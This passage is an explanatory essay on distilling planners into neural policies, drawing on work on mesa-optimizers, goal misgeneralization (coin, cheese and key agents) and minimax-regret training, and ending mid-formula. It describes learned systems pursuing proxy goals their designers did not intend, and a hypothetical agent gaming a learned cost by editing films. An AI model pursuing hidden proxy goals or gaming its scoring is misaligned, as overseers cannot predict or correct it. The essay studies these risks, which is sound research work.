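# Goals a distilled policy can acquire that the planner's cost function lacks

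## How a planner is distilled into a policy

Robot arms, driving software and chess programs often choose their actions by planning. A planner is a program that predicts the results of candidate action sequences and picks the sequence with the lowest total cost. Its two main parts are a world model and a cost function. The world model predicts the next state of the surroundings from the current state and an action. The cost function is an explicit rule that scores each predicted state. Much of the literature uses reward instead, which is cost with the sign reversed. Engineers write the cost function, so they can read, dispute and change it.

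Planning is slow because the program has to run its world model many times before every move. Engineers therefore often record the planner's choices and train a neural network, called a policy, to reproduce them. This training is called distillation. The policy maps the current situation directly to an action without searching or consulting the cost function, which can save a great deal of time. But a network that has learned to act as the planner acts may not have learned to pursue what the planner's cost measured, because a different aim could have led to the same actions in every training situation. Many planners also count costs only a few steps ahead, and it is unclear whether a network trained on their choices will disregard the distant future as well.

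### One planning cycle

The computer scientist Yann LeCun described the whole arrangement in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), a position paper proposing a design for autonomous agents. He does not claim to have invented its components. Control engineers have used predictive models in this way since the 1950s, under the name model-predictive control.

A cycle begins with perception: the system turns its sensor readings into an estimate of the current state, s[0]. The actor, the module that proposes actions, puts forward a whole sequence of them, a[0], a[1] and so on up to a last step T. The world model then predicts where the sequence would lead, one step at a time, with each prediction feeding the next: s[t+1] = Pred(s[t], a[t]). The cost module scores every predicted state and adds up the scores:

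F = C(s[1]) + C(s[2]) + … + C(s[T])

The actor revises the sequence to reduce F. If the world model and the cost are smooth functions, it can follow the gradient by calculating how a small change in each action would alter the total. If they aren't smooth, or if the actions are discrete moves as in a board game, it can search through alternatives instead. The system keeps proposing, predicting, scoring and revising until the actor settles on a low-cost sequence. It then executes only the first action, or the first few, and discards the rest. It perceives and plans again from its new state, so a poor prediction about the third step does limited harm.

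A planner's horizon is the number of future steps whose costs it counts when choosing actions. Engineers call this a receding horizon because it moves forward with every new plan. Since the cost function is known, the planner can calculate the predicted cost of an action without taking it. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (Dawid and LeCun, 2023) gives this as the difference from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the rewards that follow its own trial actions.

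Suppose a delivery cart has to reach a parcel inside a building. The cart moves at every step and plans three steps ahead. Each predicted state costs 1 for every step of distance between the cart and the parcel, plus 10 if the cart enters a wet spot at that step. The parcel is four steps straight ahead, and the next spot is wet. Driving straight on has predicted costs of 13 (three steps still to go, plus 10), then 2, then 1, for a total of 16. Moving over to the dry side of the corridor leaves the cart five steps from the parcel, then four, then three, for a total of 12. The planner picks the sideways route because its total is lower, and anyone can see this reason by comparing the two totals. The cart then makes the first move of that route, and the planner plans again.

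In every building where the engineers run the cart, the parcel stands under a yellow lamp and cones mark the wet floors. The cost function has no term for lamps or cones.

### The fixed cost and the critic

In LeCun's design, the C in the formula above has two components, C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s). The first, the intrinsic cost, is hard-wired and measures the agent's immediate "discomfort". For a robot, it might include terms that rise with excessive force on a joint or a low battery, or a term that falls when a legged robot stands upright. A module called the configurator can change the weights of these terms from task to task, but learning does not change the terms themselves. LeCun insists on keeping them fixed to guard against a gradual drift towards bad behaviour.

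The second component is the critic, which is trained to estimate costs beyond the planner's horizon. LeCun's agent keeps a memory of past states and the intrinsic cost at each moment. To train the critic, the agent retrieves an old state s[τ] and the intrinsic cost recorded some time δ later, IC(s[τ+δ]), and adjusts the critic to shrink the squared error between that cost and the critic's prediction, TC(s[τ]). In more elaborate versions, the critic predicts a stream of future costs, with each further step weighted down by a discount factor that ranges from 0 (only the present counts) to 1.

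LeCun states that the agent's ultimate goal is to minimise intrinsic cost over the long run. In his design, a critic predicts long-term outcomes so that the agent doesn't have to run its compute-heavy world model that far ahead. A planner with a bounded horizon is therefore short-sighted only if it has no critic to estimate the costs beyond that horizon.

The cart shows the difference. Let it stand at a junction from which one corridor reaches the parcel in six steps and another in seven, and let a wet floor block the shorter corridor at the fourth step. Over three steps the shorter corridor costs 5 + 4 + 3 = 12 and the longer one 6 + 5 + 4 = 15, so a three-step planner takes the shorter. When it arrives at the water, going through costs 13 over the next three steps and shuttling back and forth costs 11, so the cart shuttles, and goes on shuttling. An accurate critic would have added the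 remaining costs at the junction, 13 for the shorter corridor and 6 for the longer. The totals are then 25 and 21, and the same three-step planner takes the dry route from the start. (The cart has no critic unless one is mentioned.)

Real systems do use the combination. Boyalakuntla, Liu and Boularias (2026), in *Beyond Policy Alignment*, describe a robot controller with a default horizon of just three steps. It scores a candidate plan by the discounted rewards that its model predicts for those steps plus the discounted value that a critic assigns to the state at the end:

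γ⁰R(z₀, a₀) + γ¹R(z₁, a₁) + γ²R(z₂, a₂) + γ³V(z₃)

Here z is the model's internal description of the state, R the predicted reward, γ the discount factor and V the critic's estimate. V may contain most of what the controller takes into account, but the critic is itself a trained network and can be wrong. Boyalakuntla and colleagues keep several critics and subtract a penalty when their estimates differ. This kind of planner looks further ahead than the cart does, but engineers can no longer directly see everything that influences its choices.

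### From Mode-2 to Mode-1

LeCun calls acting by planning "Mode-2" and acting directly from a policy "Mode-1", after psychologist Daniel Kahneman's slow and fast systems of thought. Mode-2 is demanding in his design because the agent has a single world model, which can serve only one task at a time. Mode-1 needs one pass through a network, and several policies can run at once.

The step from one to the other is short. The agent runs in Mode-2 and produces an optimal action sequence, which LeCun writes with a small mark over the letter: ǎ[0], ǎ[1] and so on. A training procedure then adjusts the parameters of the policy A to minimise

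D(ǎ[t], A(s[t]))

where D is a divergence, a measure of how far the policy's action lies from the planner's in the same state. It is zero when the two agree. Averaged over all the recorded states, this is the distillation loss. LeCun describes the result as amortized inference: the agent does the expensive calculation during training and afterwards draws on a cheap approximation of it, either to act at once or to give a later planning run a good starting point. The cost function appears nowhere in the loss. It has shaped the actions ǎ, and after that the policy gets only states and actions to learn from, which is why its own goal becomes an open question once the cost is gone.

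The choice of D depends on the actions. The squared difference works for motor commands, but chess programs need something else because their search returns a spread of promising moves rather than one. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) explains the method that AlphaZero made famous, in which a tree search explores possible continuations and the share of visits each move receives becomes the policy's target. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) gives the loss for one such network. Up to a constant that training cannot change, it equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the search's distribution p to the policy's distribution q, which is the sum over all moves of p·log(p/q). The ratio grows without limit as q approaches zero, so the loss is large if the network gives almost no probability to a move that the search visited often. The network therefore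 learns how the search spread its visits across moves, as well as which move it visited most.

A policy can have a low loss on the planner's own data and still behave badly. In *Coupled State-Space Modelling, Control, and Policy Distillation for Hybrid Rigid-Pneumatic Manipulators*, Samuel and Verma (2026) distilled a predictive controller for a simulated arm that combines motorised joints with air-driven folding segments. On the two-segment arm, a policy trained by plain copying reached and held its target in 55.4 per cent of trials and collided in 16 per cent, although the controller never collided. Because the controller stayed clear of collisions, its records held no examples of how to act near a collision, and small errors carried the policy into states it had never seen. Samuel and Verma then let the policy drive the arm, had the controller label every state the policy reached with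 the action it would have taken, and trained again on the enlarged data. After two rounds of this procedure, called DAgger, the policy succeeded in 93.7 per cent of trials and never collided.

### Where engineers use it

Planners are usually distilled for speed. Samuel and Verma's controller could not finish its calculation within the arm's 5-millisecond control step. The distilled network needed 0.18 milliseconds for two segments and 0.32 for three, making each decision 68 to 170 times faster, though they tested it only in simulation. Boyalakuntla and colleagues moved their system from simulation to a real arm that fits a wrench onto a nut. In their system, the policy learns from the planner's actions and also sends proposals back to the planner.

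Distillation also lets engineers replace the planner's inputs with ones available to a machine outside the laboratory. The planner in Shcherba and Toussaint's *Policy Distillation from a Model-Based Expert for Non-Prehensile Manipulation* needs the exact position and shape of every object. They used it to generate 1,000 trajectories for pushing a cylinder and for hooking a box off a shelf, and trained policies that work from camera images. Policies trained only in simulation were not precise enough for a real robot, so the researchers also ran the planner on the physical arm to collect about 250 more samples. Policies trained on real observations succeeded in 68 per cent of 50 pushing trials and 40 per cent of 50 shelf trials.

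Driving research has followed the same pattern. In *LEAD*, Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) trained a network to drive from cameras and other sensors by copying an expert program that reads the exact state of the driving simulator. The expert is a planner in a looser sense than LeCun's, because it searches for a route and forecasts collisions but brakes by rule instead of minimising one summed cost. The resulting policy scored 95 out of 100 on Bench2Drive, a benchmark of short simulated routes. In chess, the strongest network that picks its move in a single pass, without search, comes from the open-source project Leela Chess Zero and learned from the visit counts of a tree search. Miłosz and colleagues rate the best of these searchless networks at up to human master level.

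### Horizon, training signal and motivation

Three things in this setup can be called "short-sighted". One is the planner's horizon, a program setting that an engineer can look up. It is three steps for the cart and twenty-five steps, or half a second of motion, for Samuel and Verma's controller.

The distillation loss is a myopic training signal, meaning that it scores each action by itself and ignores its later effects. If the cart's policy turns left where the planner turned right, the penalty is the same whether the left turn wastes one step or leads into a flooded hall. Even if a chess search follows a line to checkmate, the loss only compares the policy's move probabilities with the search's, one position at a time. Samuel and Verma consider this an advantage. Reinforcement learning on their two-segment arm had stalled at 46.8 per cent success, which they attributed to credit assignment,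 the difficulty of working out which earlier action caused a later result. Distillation avoids this difficulty because every state comes with its own correct answer.

Some systems that copy a planner train the policy on more than imitation. Boyalakuntla and colleagues use a policy loss that also favours actions to which the critic assigns a high value, and that gives more weight to copied actions from episodes that turned out well. Both features let an action's later effects influence training, so an argument that assumes a purely myopic loss needs changes before it applies to their policy.

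Myopic motivation, by contrast, is a property of the trained system. A system has it if it gives no weight to outcomes beyond a short horizon. This can't be looked up in a settings file, and it does not follow by definition from a short planning horizon or a myopic loss. For example, a policy might copy a three-step planner that has an excellent critic. The horizon is then short and the loss is myopic, but the policy reproduces far-sighted choices. Evidence and argument are needed to determine what motivation such a training process tends to produce.

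### Proxy goals and two kinds of failure

A proxy goal leads to the same actions as the intended goal in training but different actions elsewhere. In the cart's surroundings, an obvious candidate is to reach the yellow lamp and avoid cones. Suppose this goal is written as a cost of 1 for each step of distance from the lamp and 10 for entering an area with cones. In every training building, this cost has exactly the same values as the real one, including the 16 and the 12.

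In a new building, the lamp might hang in an empty corner while the parcel sits by the door. If the policy steers the cart around the furniture to the lamp, that is goal misgeneralization, the competent pursuit of a proxy goal in a new situation. If the cart spins in a doorway or drives into a wall, the policy has a capability failure, meaning that its behaviour in a new situation is incompetent and serves no goal. The colliding arm is also a capability failure.

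Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In their best-known case, an agent learned a video game in which the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end, but it generally ignored the coin. They also offer a formal test. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns low reward in the new environment and its behaviour is, on average, more probable if it comes from an agent pursuing some reward function than if it comes from a mechanism with no goal. Applying the test requires a prior probability for each possible goal and mechanism, and Langosco and colleagues calculated it explicitly only for a small grid world. Because the test concerns behaviour, a policy can meet it without anything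 inside the network representing a goal.

This can happen even when the cost function is well written. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) stresses that a system can competently pursue the wrong goal even when its designers specified the right one. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) distinguishes this from goal misspecification, where the stated objective fails to capture what people want. If the cart's engineers had left staircases out of the cost function, the planner would steer the cart down them, and a policy that copied the planner faithfully would do the same. In the lamp case, by contrast, the planner would have gone to the parcel.

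The two kinds of failure also call for different remedies. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) illustrates this with a system that plans using a learned model of reward. A better world model would probably make the system more competent in new surroundings. But if the learned reward is systematically biased, the better world model also makes the system more effective at achieving the wrong goal.

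Two candidate goals can be told apart by behaviour only in a distinguishing situation, where the best action differs between them. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) defines a non-distinguishing level as a training environment in which every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. Training on such levels therefore cannot discourage a policy from pursuing the proxy. All of the cart's training buildings are non-distinguishing levels.

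## Why removing the explicit cost leaves the policy's goal open

The cart's engineers have recorded the planner's choices, trained the policy on them and switched the planner off. The argument that they can no longer be sure what the cart will pursue has five premises:

1. The planner works out every choice afresh from its cost function.
2. The distillation loss compares the policy's actions with the planner's, and only in the states that the engineers sampled.
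3. More than one internal criterion would produce those actions.
4. Some of these criteria recommend different actions in other states.
5. Nothing in the loss favours one of them over another.

If all five are true, a low loss does not establish that the policy pursues what the cost measured. The policy might still pursue exactly that, or it might pursue nothing, since "criterion" here means whatever inside the network determines the action. It could be a goal, a set of habits or a table of memorised moves.

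### Editing the cost

Suppose the engineers fit the cart with waterproof wheels and lower the wet-floor cost from 10 to 0. Going round the wet spot to the parcel costs 12, and driving straight through it used to cost 16. Driving through now costs 3 + 2 + 1 = 6, so the planner takes that route in its next cycle. Because driving through costs 6 plus the wet-floor cost, the engineers can calculate beforehand that the planner will go round this spot if the wet-floor cost is above 6 and drive through if it is below.

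The policy still goes round wet floors, because its parameters reflect choices the planner made under the old cost setting. The engineers cannot find a labelled entry in the network for the old 10-point penalty for wet floors. If the policy responds to cones instead, it may contain nothing about wet floors. To change its behaviour, they have to rerun the planner with the new cost setting, record its choices and retrain the policy.

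LeCun gives a related reason for building agents around an objective. He considers an objective simpler to engineer than a directly programmed behaviour, and also more robust, because unexpected conditions may invalidate a "preordained behavior", while an agent with an objective can find another way to satisfy it. He lists training a policy to reproduce an expert's actions as a separate method and does not rank it. His argument applies only partly to a distilled policy, because a good one copes with many states that were absent from its training data. The policy can respond sensibly to a new situation if its training happened to prepare it, but it has no cost from which to work out a response.

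The planner's flexibility is limited because it can choose only among the action sequences that its search tries. Byravan, Hasenclever and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of this limit on simulated robots in *Evaluating Model-Based Planning and Planner Amortization for Continuous Control*. They gave the planner the true reward function and the simulator itself as a perfect world model. On the hardest task, in which a humanoid with 20 degrees of freedom has to move into one target pose after another, a planner that drew its candidate actions at random scored about 11, while a well-trained agent scored about 730. Drawing the candidates from a network that had learned typical movements from such an agent raised the planner's score to 178. So an edit to the cost changes the ranking of candidate plans at once, but the robot's behaviour improves only if the search finds a better plan.

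### What the loss compares

Many engineers train the policy on more than the planner's chosen action. Chess networks often learn from a search's visit counts, and some projects train a network on the planner's scores. These richer labels rule out some criteria, but they would not help with the cart. The lamp-and-cone cost gives the same totals as the real cost in every training building, so a policy that learned to predict the totals perfectly could have learned either one. The ambiguity here comes more from the narrow range of sampled states than from training only on actions.

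*Interactive Agent Modeling by Learning to Probe* (Shu, Xiong and colleagues, 2018) gives an early example with a real path planner. The planner searches for the shortest way from the bottom corner of a room to the upper part, through a gap in the middle wall. During training the gap is always at the left end. A network that copies the planner is shown only one path, and it may learn this path without learning that the planner is looking for a gap. Shu and colleagues then trained a second agent to move pieces of the wall, which forced the planner to take other routes. Networks trained on these varied demonstrations predicted the planner's moves in unfamiliar layouts much more accurately than networks trained only in the fixed room.

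A wider sample of states therefore leaves fewer possible criteria, and the sample becomes wider still if the planner also labels states that the policy itself reaches. Neither measure covers every state. Ordinary chess games, for example, reach new positions within a few moves, however many games the training data contains.

### Criteria that training cannot separate

The lamp and the cones are one alternative to the cart's real cost, but a simpler alternative differs from it only in how heavily it penalises wet floors. Suppose that going round a wet floor never added more than 6 to the cart's total distance cost in any training building. A policy that penalises wet floors by 7 then makes the same choices in training as one that penalises them by 10. In a new building where the dry route adds 8, the first policy drives the cart through the water and the second takes it round.

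Other alternatives always lead to the same choices as the real costs. For example, a policy whose internal costs are all exactly double the real ones picks the same route in every possible building. The fourth premise is therefore true of some pairs of criteria and false of others, and the difference between two criteria matters for behaviour only if they lead to different routes in some building.

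*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) provided the standard vocabulary for objectives that arise inside trained networks. It distinguishes what training has optimised a system to do, its "purpose", from what the system itself optimises for, its "goal", if it has one. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap is not an optimizer, because its designer optimised it to keep water in the bottle and the cap itself doesn't search for anything.

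Training is an optimizer because it searches for parameters that score well on a "base objective", such as a loss or a reward. If it produces a network that also runs a search, Hubinger and colleagues call the network a mesa-optimizer and the objective it uses a mesa-objective. The mesa-objective is whatever objective training found that led to good performance on the training data, not one a programmer wrote. They point out that the network's output no longer depends on the base objective once training ends. In their example, an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. In a maze with blue doors and red objects, it may go to the doors or to the red objects, because either aim would have earned a perfect score in training.

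They also define a "behavioral objective", the objective a system appears to optimise from the outside. Every system trivially has one, since even a bottle cap can be said to optimise for behaving like a bottle cap. A policy that heads for lamps out of habit, with no search inside, would have one but no mesa-objective. It would still leave the parcel by the door, so the five premises do not depend on the network being an optimiser.

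In their examples, the base objective is usually the reward. In distillation, it is the imitation loss, so the planner's cost affects the policy indirectly, through the planner's actions. The criterion can change when the planner turns its cost into actions, or when the policy learns to imitate them. If the planner searches poorly, its actions may not reflect its cost, and the policy may then reproduce those actions using some other criterion.

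Whether training produces a network that searches depends on the task, according to Hubinger and colleagues. They offer a toy model in which training can spend P bits of optimisation on N kinds of situation that each need a different policy. A network that performs x bits of search for itself costs f(x) bits to find, so the optimisation available in each situation is

(P − f(x))/N + x

If a policy has to handle N situations, one more bit of internal search is worthwhile as long as training needs fewer than N extra bits to find it. Internal search is therefore more useful when there are more situations, because training would otherwise have to prepare for each one separately. A penalty on running time instead favours heuristics prepared in advance. A distilled policy is under both pressures, because it has to handle varied situations and usually gets one pass through the network for each decision.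 This argument is theoretical, and Hubinger and colleagues expected learned optimizers mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019.

The fifth premise concerns only the loss, so the premises show only that the loss leaves the goal open. Other parts of training may still favour one goal. Two criteria that give identical actions on all the recorded states have identical losses, but a network may learn one much more readily than the other. Hubinger and colleagues note that neural networks tend to fit simple functions even when nobody penalises complexity. For the cart, a bright yellow lamp may well be simpler to detect than a parcel. Engineers who understood these tendencies could predict which criterion the network would learn.

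### Two planners copied into networks

Attempts at distillation show how well the copying works, and two of them have features that look at first like a lost goal. In the main experiments of the first, by Byravan and colleagues, the planner looked ten steps ahead and compared 250 sampled candidates. The robots followed the planner half of the time and the policy the other half. The policy learned from the records by off-policy reinforcement learning, so it learned which actions raise the reward from data that came partly from a different controller.

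With the planner running, the robots collected more reward on the target-pose tasks than robots trained by the same method without a planner. When the researchers removed the planner, the network alone did only about as well as one trained without it. They suspected that the planner's movements differed too much from the policy's own for this kind of learning to work well. The gap did not appear on simpler walking tasks.

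The next experiment makes it unlikely that this weakness means the goal disappears along with the planner. Byravan and colleagues added an imitation term to the loss, so that the policy also learned to reproduce the recorded actions. The resulting system learned fastest and performed best, both with and without the planner, and they concluded that one can distil a planner "without any loss of performance". Imitation fixed the weakness, which had been a capability problem of the earlier training method.

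Their results do not show what goal the successful policy pursues, because the researchers scored it on the tasks it had trained for, where a proxy goal would earn the same reward as the real one. Researchers still combine imitation with learned values, as in the wrench-fitting robot that Boyalakuntla and colleagues described in 2026.

*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger test, in chess. The researchers took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16, then the strongest chess engine, evaluate every legal move in about 530 million positions. This produced 15.3 billion evaluations, at 50 milliseconds each. The researchers converted each evaluation into a percentage chance of winning and divided the range from 0 to 100 into 128 equal bins. They then trained transformers, the type of network behind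 language models, to predict the right bin from the position and the move. To play, the program picks the legal move with the highest expected value according to the network, without searching through replies.

The largest network, with 270 million parameters, solved 95.4 per cent of 10,000 chess puzzles, against 99.8 per cent for the Stockfish setting that had supplied the labels. Its Elo rating, the usual measure of playing strength, was 2895 in fast games against humans on Lichess, which Ruoss and colleagues describe as grandmaster level. Against other programs its rating was 2299, compared with 2713 for the labelling Stockfish. Any comparison with the earlier distillation examples has to allow for the fact that these networks learned the planner's scores, and the researchers trained on its chosen moves only in side experiments. Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that ChessFormer, a transformer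 published by the Leela Chess Zero project in the same year, outperforms theirs at a comparable size with less computation.

Ruoss and colleagues' network had an odd weakness in won positions. In a game against a human, the smallest version could have forced checkmate in three moves but chose a line that took five. A longer mate still wins, but the network might switch to a third line on the next move, and could keep switching until it blundered or drew. Ruoss and colleagues trace the weakness to the labels. When Stockfish finds a forced mate, it outputs the number of moves, but they recorded every forced mate as a 100 per cent chance of winning, so mate in three and mate in five received the same label. Under their conversion formula, every lead worth more than about 13 pawns also falls into the top bin.

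The researchers lost the preference for winning quickly when they prepared the labels, before the network had learned anything. The network rated the two mates equally because its training data gave fast and slow wins the same rating. Copying the best move from these labels would not have restored the preference, since the researchers broke ties between equally rated moves arbitrarily.

When the network dithers and throws away a win, it also fails in capability. A label of 100 per cent is correct for a player who can finish the game as Stockfish would, but the network makes occasional tactical mistakes and cannot see its previous moves, so it has no way to stick with a line it has begun. A draw is a poor outcome by the standard the network learned, and nothing in the games suggests that it was competently pursuing some other aim, so this is not an example of goal misgeneralization. To fix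 the problem, the researchers let Stockfish choose among the network's five best moves when the network rates them all above 99 per cent and Stockfish agrees. They had to bring back the planner to recover a preference that they could not edit into the network.

### If the copy were perfect

Someone might object that the policy's internal criterion doesn't matter if the policy copies the planner well enough. A policy that takes the planner's action in every state that could arise will deliver every parcel the planner would. People in the building will get the same service whether the network represents parcels, lamps or nothing.

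The objection is correct that trouble arises only if the policy's action differs from the planner's in some state. But no finite set of recordings can rule such states out, and current copies are far from perfect even in states like those they were trained on. In side experiments with a network of 9 million parameters, Ruoss and colleagues found that it picked Stockfish's best move in 63 per cent of test positions when it learned from move values and in 57 per cent when it learned from best moves alone. Many of these disagreements are harmless, since a position may have several good moves, but they show that one cannot assume a perfect match.

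Even a perfect copy of the planner would match it only under the cost function used during distillation. If the engineers later set the wet-floor cost to 0, the planner will drive through puddles, but the copy will still go around them.

Engineers can keep some of this flexibility by making part of the goal an input. Byravan and colleagues gave their policy the target pose along with the robot's other readings and trained it on thousands of different poses. The robot can then be sent to a new pose by changing the input, without changing the network. Similarly, the configurator in LeCun's design adjusts the policy for the task at hand. The cart's engineers could vary the wet-floor cost while recording the planner and give the policy the current value as an input. If training went well, lowering that value would send the cart through the puddle. But they would have to decide in advance which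 parts of the cost they might want to change, and the policy might respond wrongly to values outside the range used in training.

### How readable was the planner's cost?

The comparison so far has favoured the planner, because the cart's cost is a short rule about distances and wet floors. LeCun's agents would score states that a trained network encodes in its own internal format, and people who work on AI safety disagree about how much of that an engineer could read. *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, an optimistic post on an online forum, argues that explicit planning makes an agent much easier to interpret, since engineers who can decode the world model's states can see what the agent intends to do.

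A commenter objected that the result would still be a mass of learned numbers with a cost function attached, and that people might not understand what the function means in the model's own terms. Another contributor replied that the states might be hard to decode, but that a planner at least offers a clear causal explanation for each action, which is that it predicted the action would lead to a particular low-cost state. The contributor thought it would be much harder to work out what a policy is trying to do from the activity inside its network. This argument depends on each part of the system performing only its intended function. According to the post, the world model or the configurator could begin to act as a hidden policy if engineers train the whole system together.

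The cost function may also contain trained parts. LeCun hard-wires the intrinsic cost but says little about how to write the terms meant to make an agent sociable or kind. Steve Byrnes, in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, suggests one way to do it. People might score video frames on questions such as whether the humans nearby are happy, and engineers would train a network on the scores and freeze it inside the intrinsic cost. The cost would then be fixed, as LeCun requires, but nobody would have written down what it measures. Byrnes points out that the frozen network has to generalise from its labelled frames to whatever the agent sees later, and the critic has to generalise from past costs to future ones.

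The last three premises also apply here, at an earlier stage. Several criteria could fit the labelled frames but disagree about new scenes, and the labels do not determine which one the frozen network uses. A planner can make the problem worse because it searches for low-cost states and may find ones that the network scores wrongly. Byrnes imagines an agent that edits films of happy people until certain textures produce absurdly good scores. A policy without search would not search for such errors, but it would copy any that the planner exploited while the engineers were recording it.

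The same complication arises in chess, where Stockfish 16 evaluates positions with a small neural network trained on the estimates of an older version that relied on human rules of thumb. Anyone can read the rule that checkmate wins, but for most positions, the score that Ruoss and colleagues trained their network to copy came from Stockfish's network.

Even so, engineers know where a planner's cost function is. They can use it to score any state and replace it if the score is wrong. Replacement takes longer when the planner uses a critic. At the cart's junction, the planner with an accurate critic compared totals of 25 for the shorter, wet corridor and 21 for the longer, dry one. Setting the wet-floor cost to 0 lowers the true total for the shorter corridor to 15. But the critic learned its estimate of 13 for the rest of that corridor when the wet-floor cost was still 10, and that estimate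 stays the same until someone retrains the critic. The planner therefore still compares 25 with 21 and takes the longer corridor, just as the policy does. The engineers can fix this by recalculating the cost of every stored state under the new setting and retraining the critic.

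## Proxy goals from regularities in the training situations

When a feature always accompanies the goal in training, a policy can learn to pursue that feature instead, as with the lamp and the cart's parcel. *CIVIL* (2025), a paper on teaching robots from camera images, gives another example. A person shows a robot how to make coffee, and the cup always stands next to a bowl. The robot may learn to track the bowl, or to infer the cup's position from the bowl's, and it will still grasp the cup every time. The person knows that only the cup matters, but the robot cannot learn this from the recordings.

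Suppose someone has moved a few of the cart's lamps, so that the lamp and the parcel are in different places in 2 per cent of the recorded states. Heading for the lamp will often still be correct in these states, because both may lie along the same corridor. If this matches the planner's action in half of them, a lamp-seeking policy disagrees with the planner in 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01 of all states, or 1,000 errors in 100,000 recorded states.

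Engineers could easily miss an error rate of 1 per cent. The chess networks that copied Stockfish failed to pick its best move in more than a third of test positions. But the 1,000 errors are all of one kind, and the network can remove them by responding to the parcel. How strongly training pushes it to do so depends on the loss. Suppose there are two possible actions in each state, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to the planner's choice. A policy that ignores the parcel does best by giving the lampward action a probability of 0.99, for an average loss of

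−0.99 ln 0.99 − 0.01 ln 0.01 ≈ 0.056

A policy that follows the parcel can reduce the loss to 0. More than four fifths of the 0.056 loss comes from the rare mismatches, so this loss function penalises them more heavily than a count of errors would.

The network might also stop making the errors without learning anything about parcels. If all the exceptions come from one building, it could learn to head for lamps everywhere except in that building. Varied exceptions are therefore likely to help more than the same number of similar ones.

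### Coins, cheese and keys

The arithmetic shows that a proxy can do little harm to performance in training, but not whether networks actually learn one. Langosco and colleagues trained a coin-collecting agent with reward, and it did learn a proxy. It trained on 100,000 generated levels of the game CoinRun, where the coin earned 10 points and nothing else earned any. The levels varied enough to teach the agent to handle unfamiliar obstacles, but the coin was always at the right-hand end.

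The researchers then trained further agents with the coin in a random place in some of the levels. Doing this in just 2 per cent of levels made the agents much better at pursuing misplaced coins, and larger shares helped more. They also worked out how often an agent that could not see the coin would touch it by accident. Even the agents trained only with the coin at the end touched it more often than that, so the coin had some influence on them.

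Similarly, a mouse agent in a maze learned to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner, and it still went to that corner when the researchers moved the cheese. They also tried placing the cheese at random within a region around the corner. The agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large, even though going to the corner no longer always led to the cheese.

In another maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. The training reward was consistent with pursuing either colour or shape, so whether this choice was a mistake depends on what the designers intended.

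The proxy can also be a means to the goal. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. They rewarded it for opening chests, each of which used up one key. When they tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, though it needed only half of them. They suggest that key-collecting was easier to learn because keys came up more often than the reward.

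It is also hard to tell from a single test which proxy an agent has learned. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that the agent in the coin experiment went to the coin's original location. Langosco and colleagues checked this by making the end wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it carried on through, so "keep moving right" describes its behaviour better. Its critic gave the highest values to positions just before the wall. The policy and the critic had trained together on the same reward but acquired different proxies. A planner that relies on a critic may therefore have a proxy in its scoring before distillation begins.

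### Telling a wrong goal from no goal

Langosco and colleagues applied their formal test in a grid world of 20 by 20 squares. The test compares two explanations for a path through the grid. Either an agent was heading for some square, with every accessible square equally likely in advance, or the path came from a "device", a fixed rule that responds only to the type of square directly ahead. Both explanations allow for some random moves. The researchers calculated how probable the path was under each explanation, and from this the probability that an agent had produced it.

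The test assigned a probability of 0.9999 that a path straight to the goal's old position came from an agent, the same as for a path to the correct goal. For a path that wandered at random until it happened on a memorised route, the probability was 0.0674. The researchers scripted these paths rather than taking them from trained networks, so the figures show that the test works on clear cases. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that the test does not formally define what counts as low reward.

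Researchers do not always strictly distinguish goal misgeneralization from capability failure. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) presents a case of goal misgeneralization in which an agent learned to reach a goal in the top right corner while avoiding lava that never moved. The policy was a decision tree, a readable series of yes-or-no rules, so the researchers could see before any test that it had not learned the general task. When they moved the goal or the lava, the agent got stuck, which is closer to a capability failure.

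### How many distinguishing levels training needs

Langosco and colleagues did not try shares between 0 and 2 per cent. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* reports experiments that start at one distinguishing level in 100,000. In one environment, a mouse earns 1 point for reaching cheese, and the proxy is to reach the top left corner, where the cheese usually is. In another, the cheese usually sits on a dish, and the proxy is to reach the dish. A third is a version of the keys and chests task. Under the standard training method, which draws levels at random from a fixed mixture, agents pursued the proxy until distinguishing levels made up about 10 per cent of the mixture in the corner and keys tasks, and about 1 per cent in the dish task. A share of distinguishing levels that is large enough to prevent one proxy can therefore be too small to prevent another.

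Training can produce a policy that pursues a proxy even if a few levels distinguish the proxy from the intended goal. Suppose the total reward in each level lies between 0 and 1, and let α be the share of distinguishing levels. A policy that pursues the proxy perfectly loses nothing on the other levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average reward is at most α below the best possible. Real training stops at some policy within a small margin ε of the best. If α is no larger than ε, that policy may be the one that pursues the proxy, though this calculation does not establish how often that will happen. If no training situation separates the two goals, even perfect optimisation can produce an agent that pursues the proxy. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves this for training processes that may return any capable agent whose behaviour in training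 is optimal.

The proposed remedy is to change which levels the agent trains on. The regret of a policy π in a level θ is the gap between the best achievable reward and what the policy achieves:

G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

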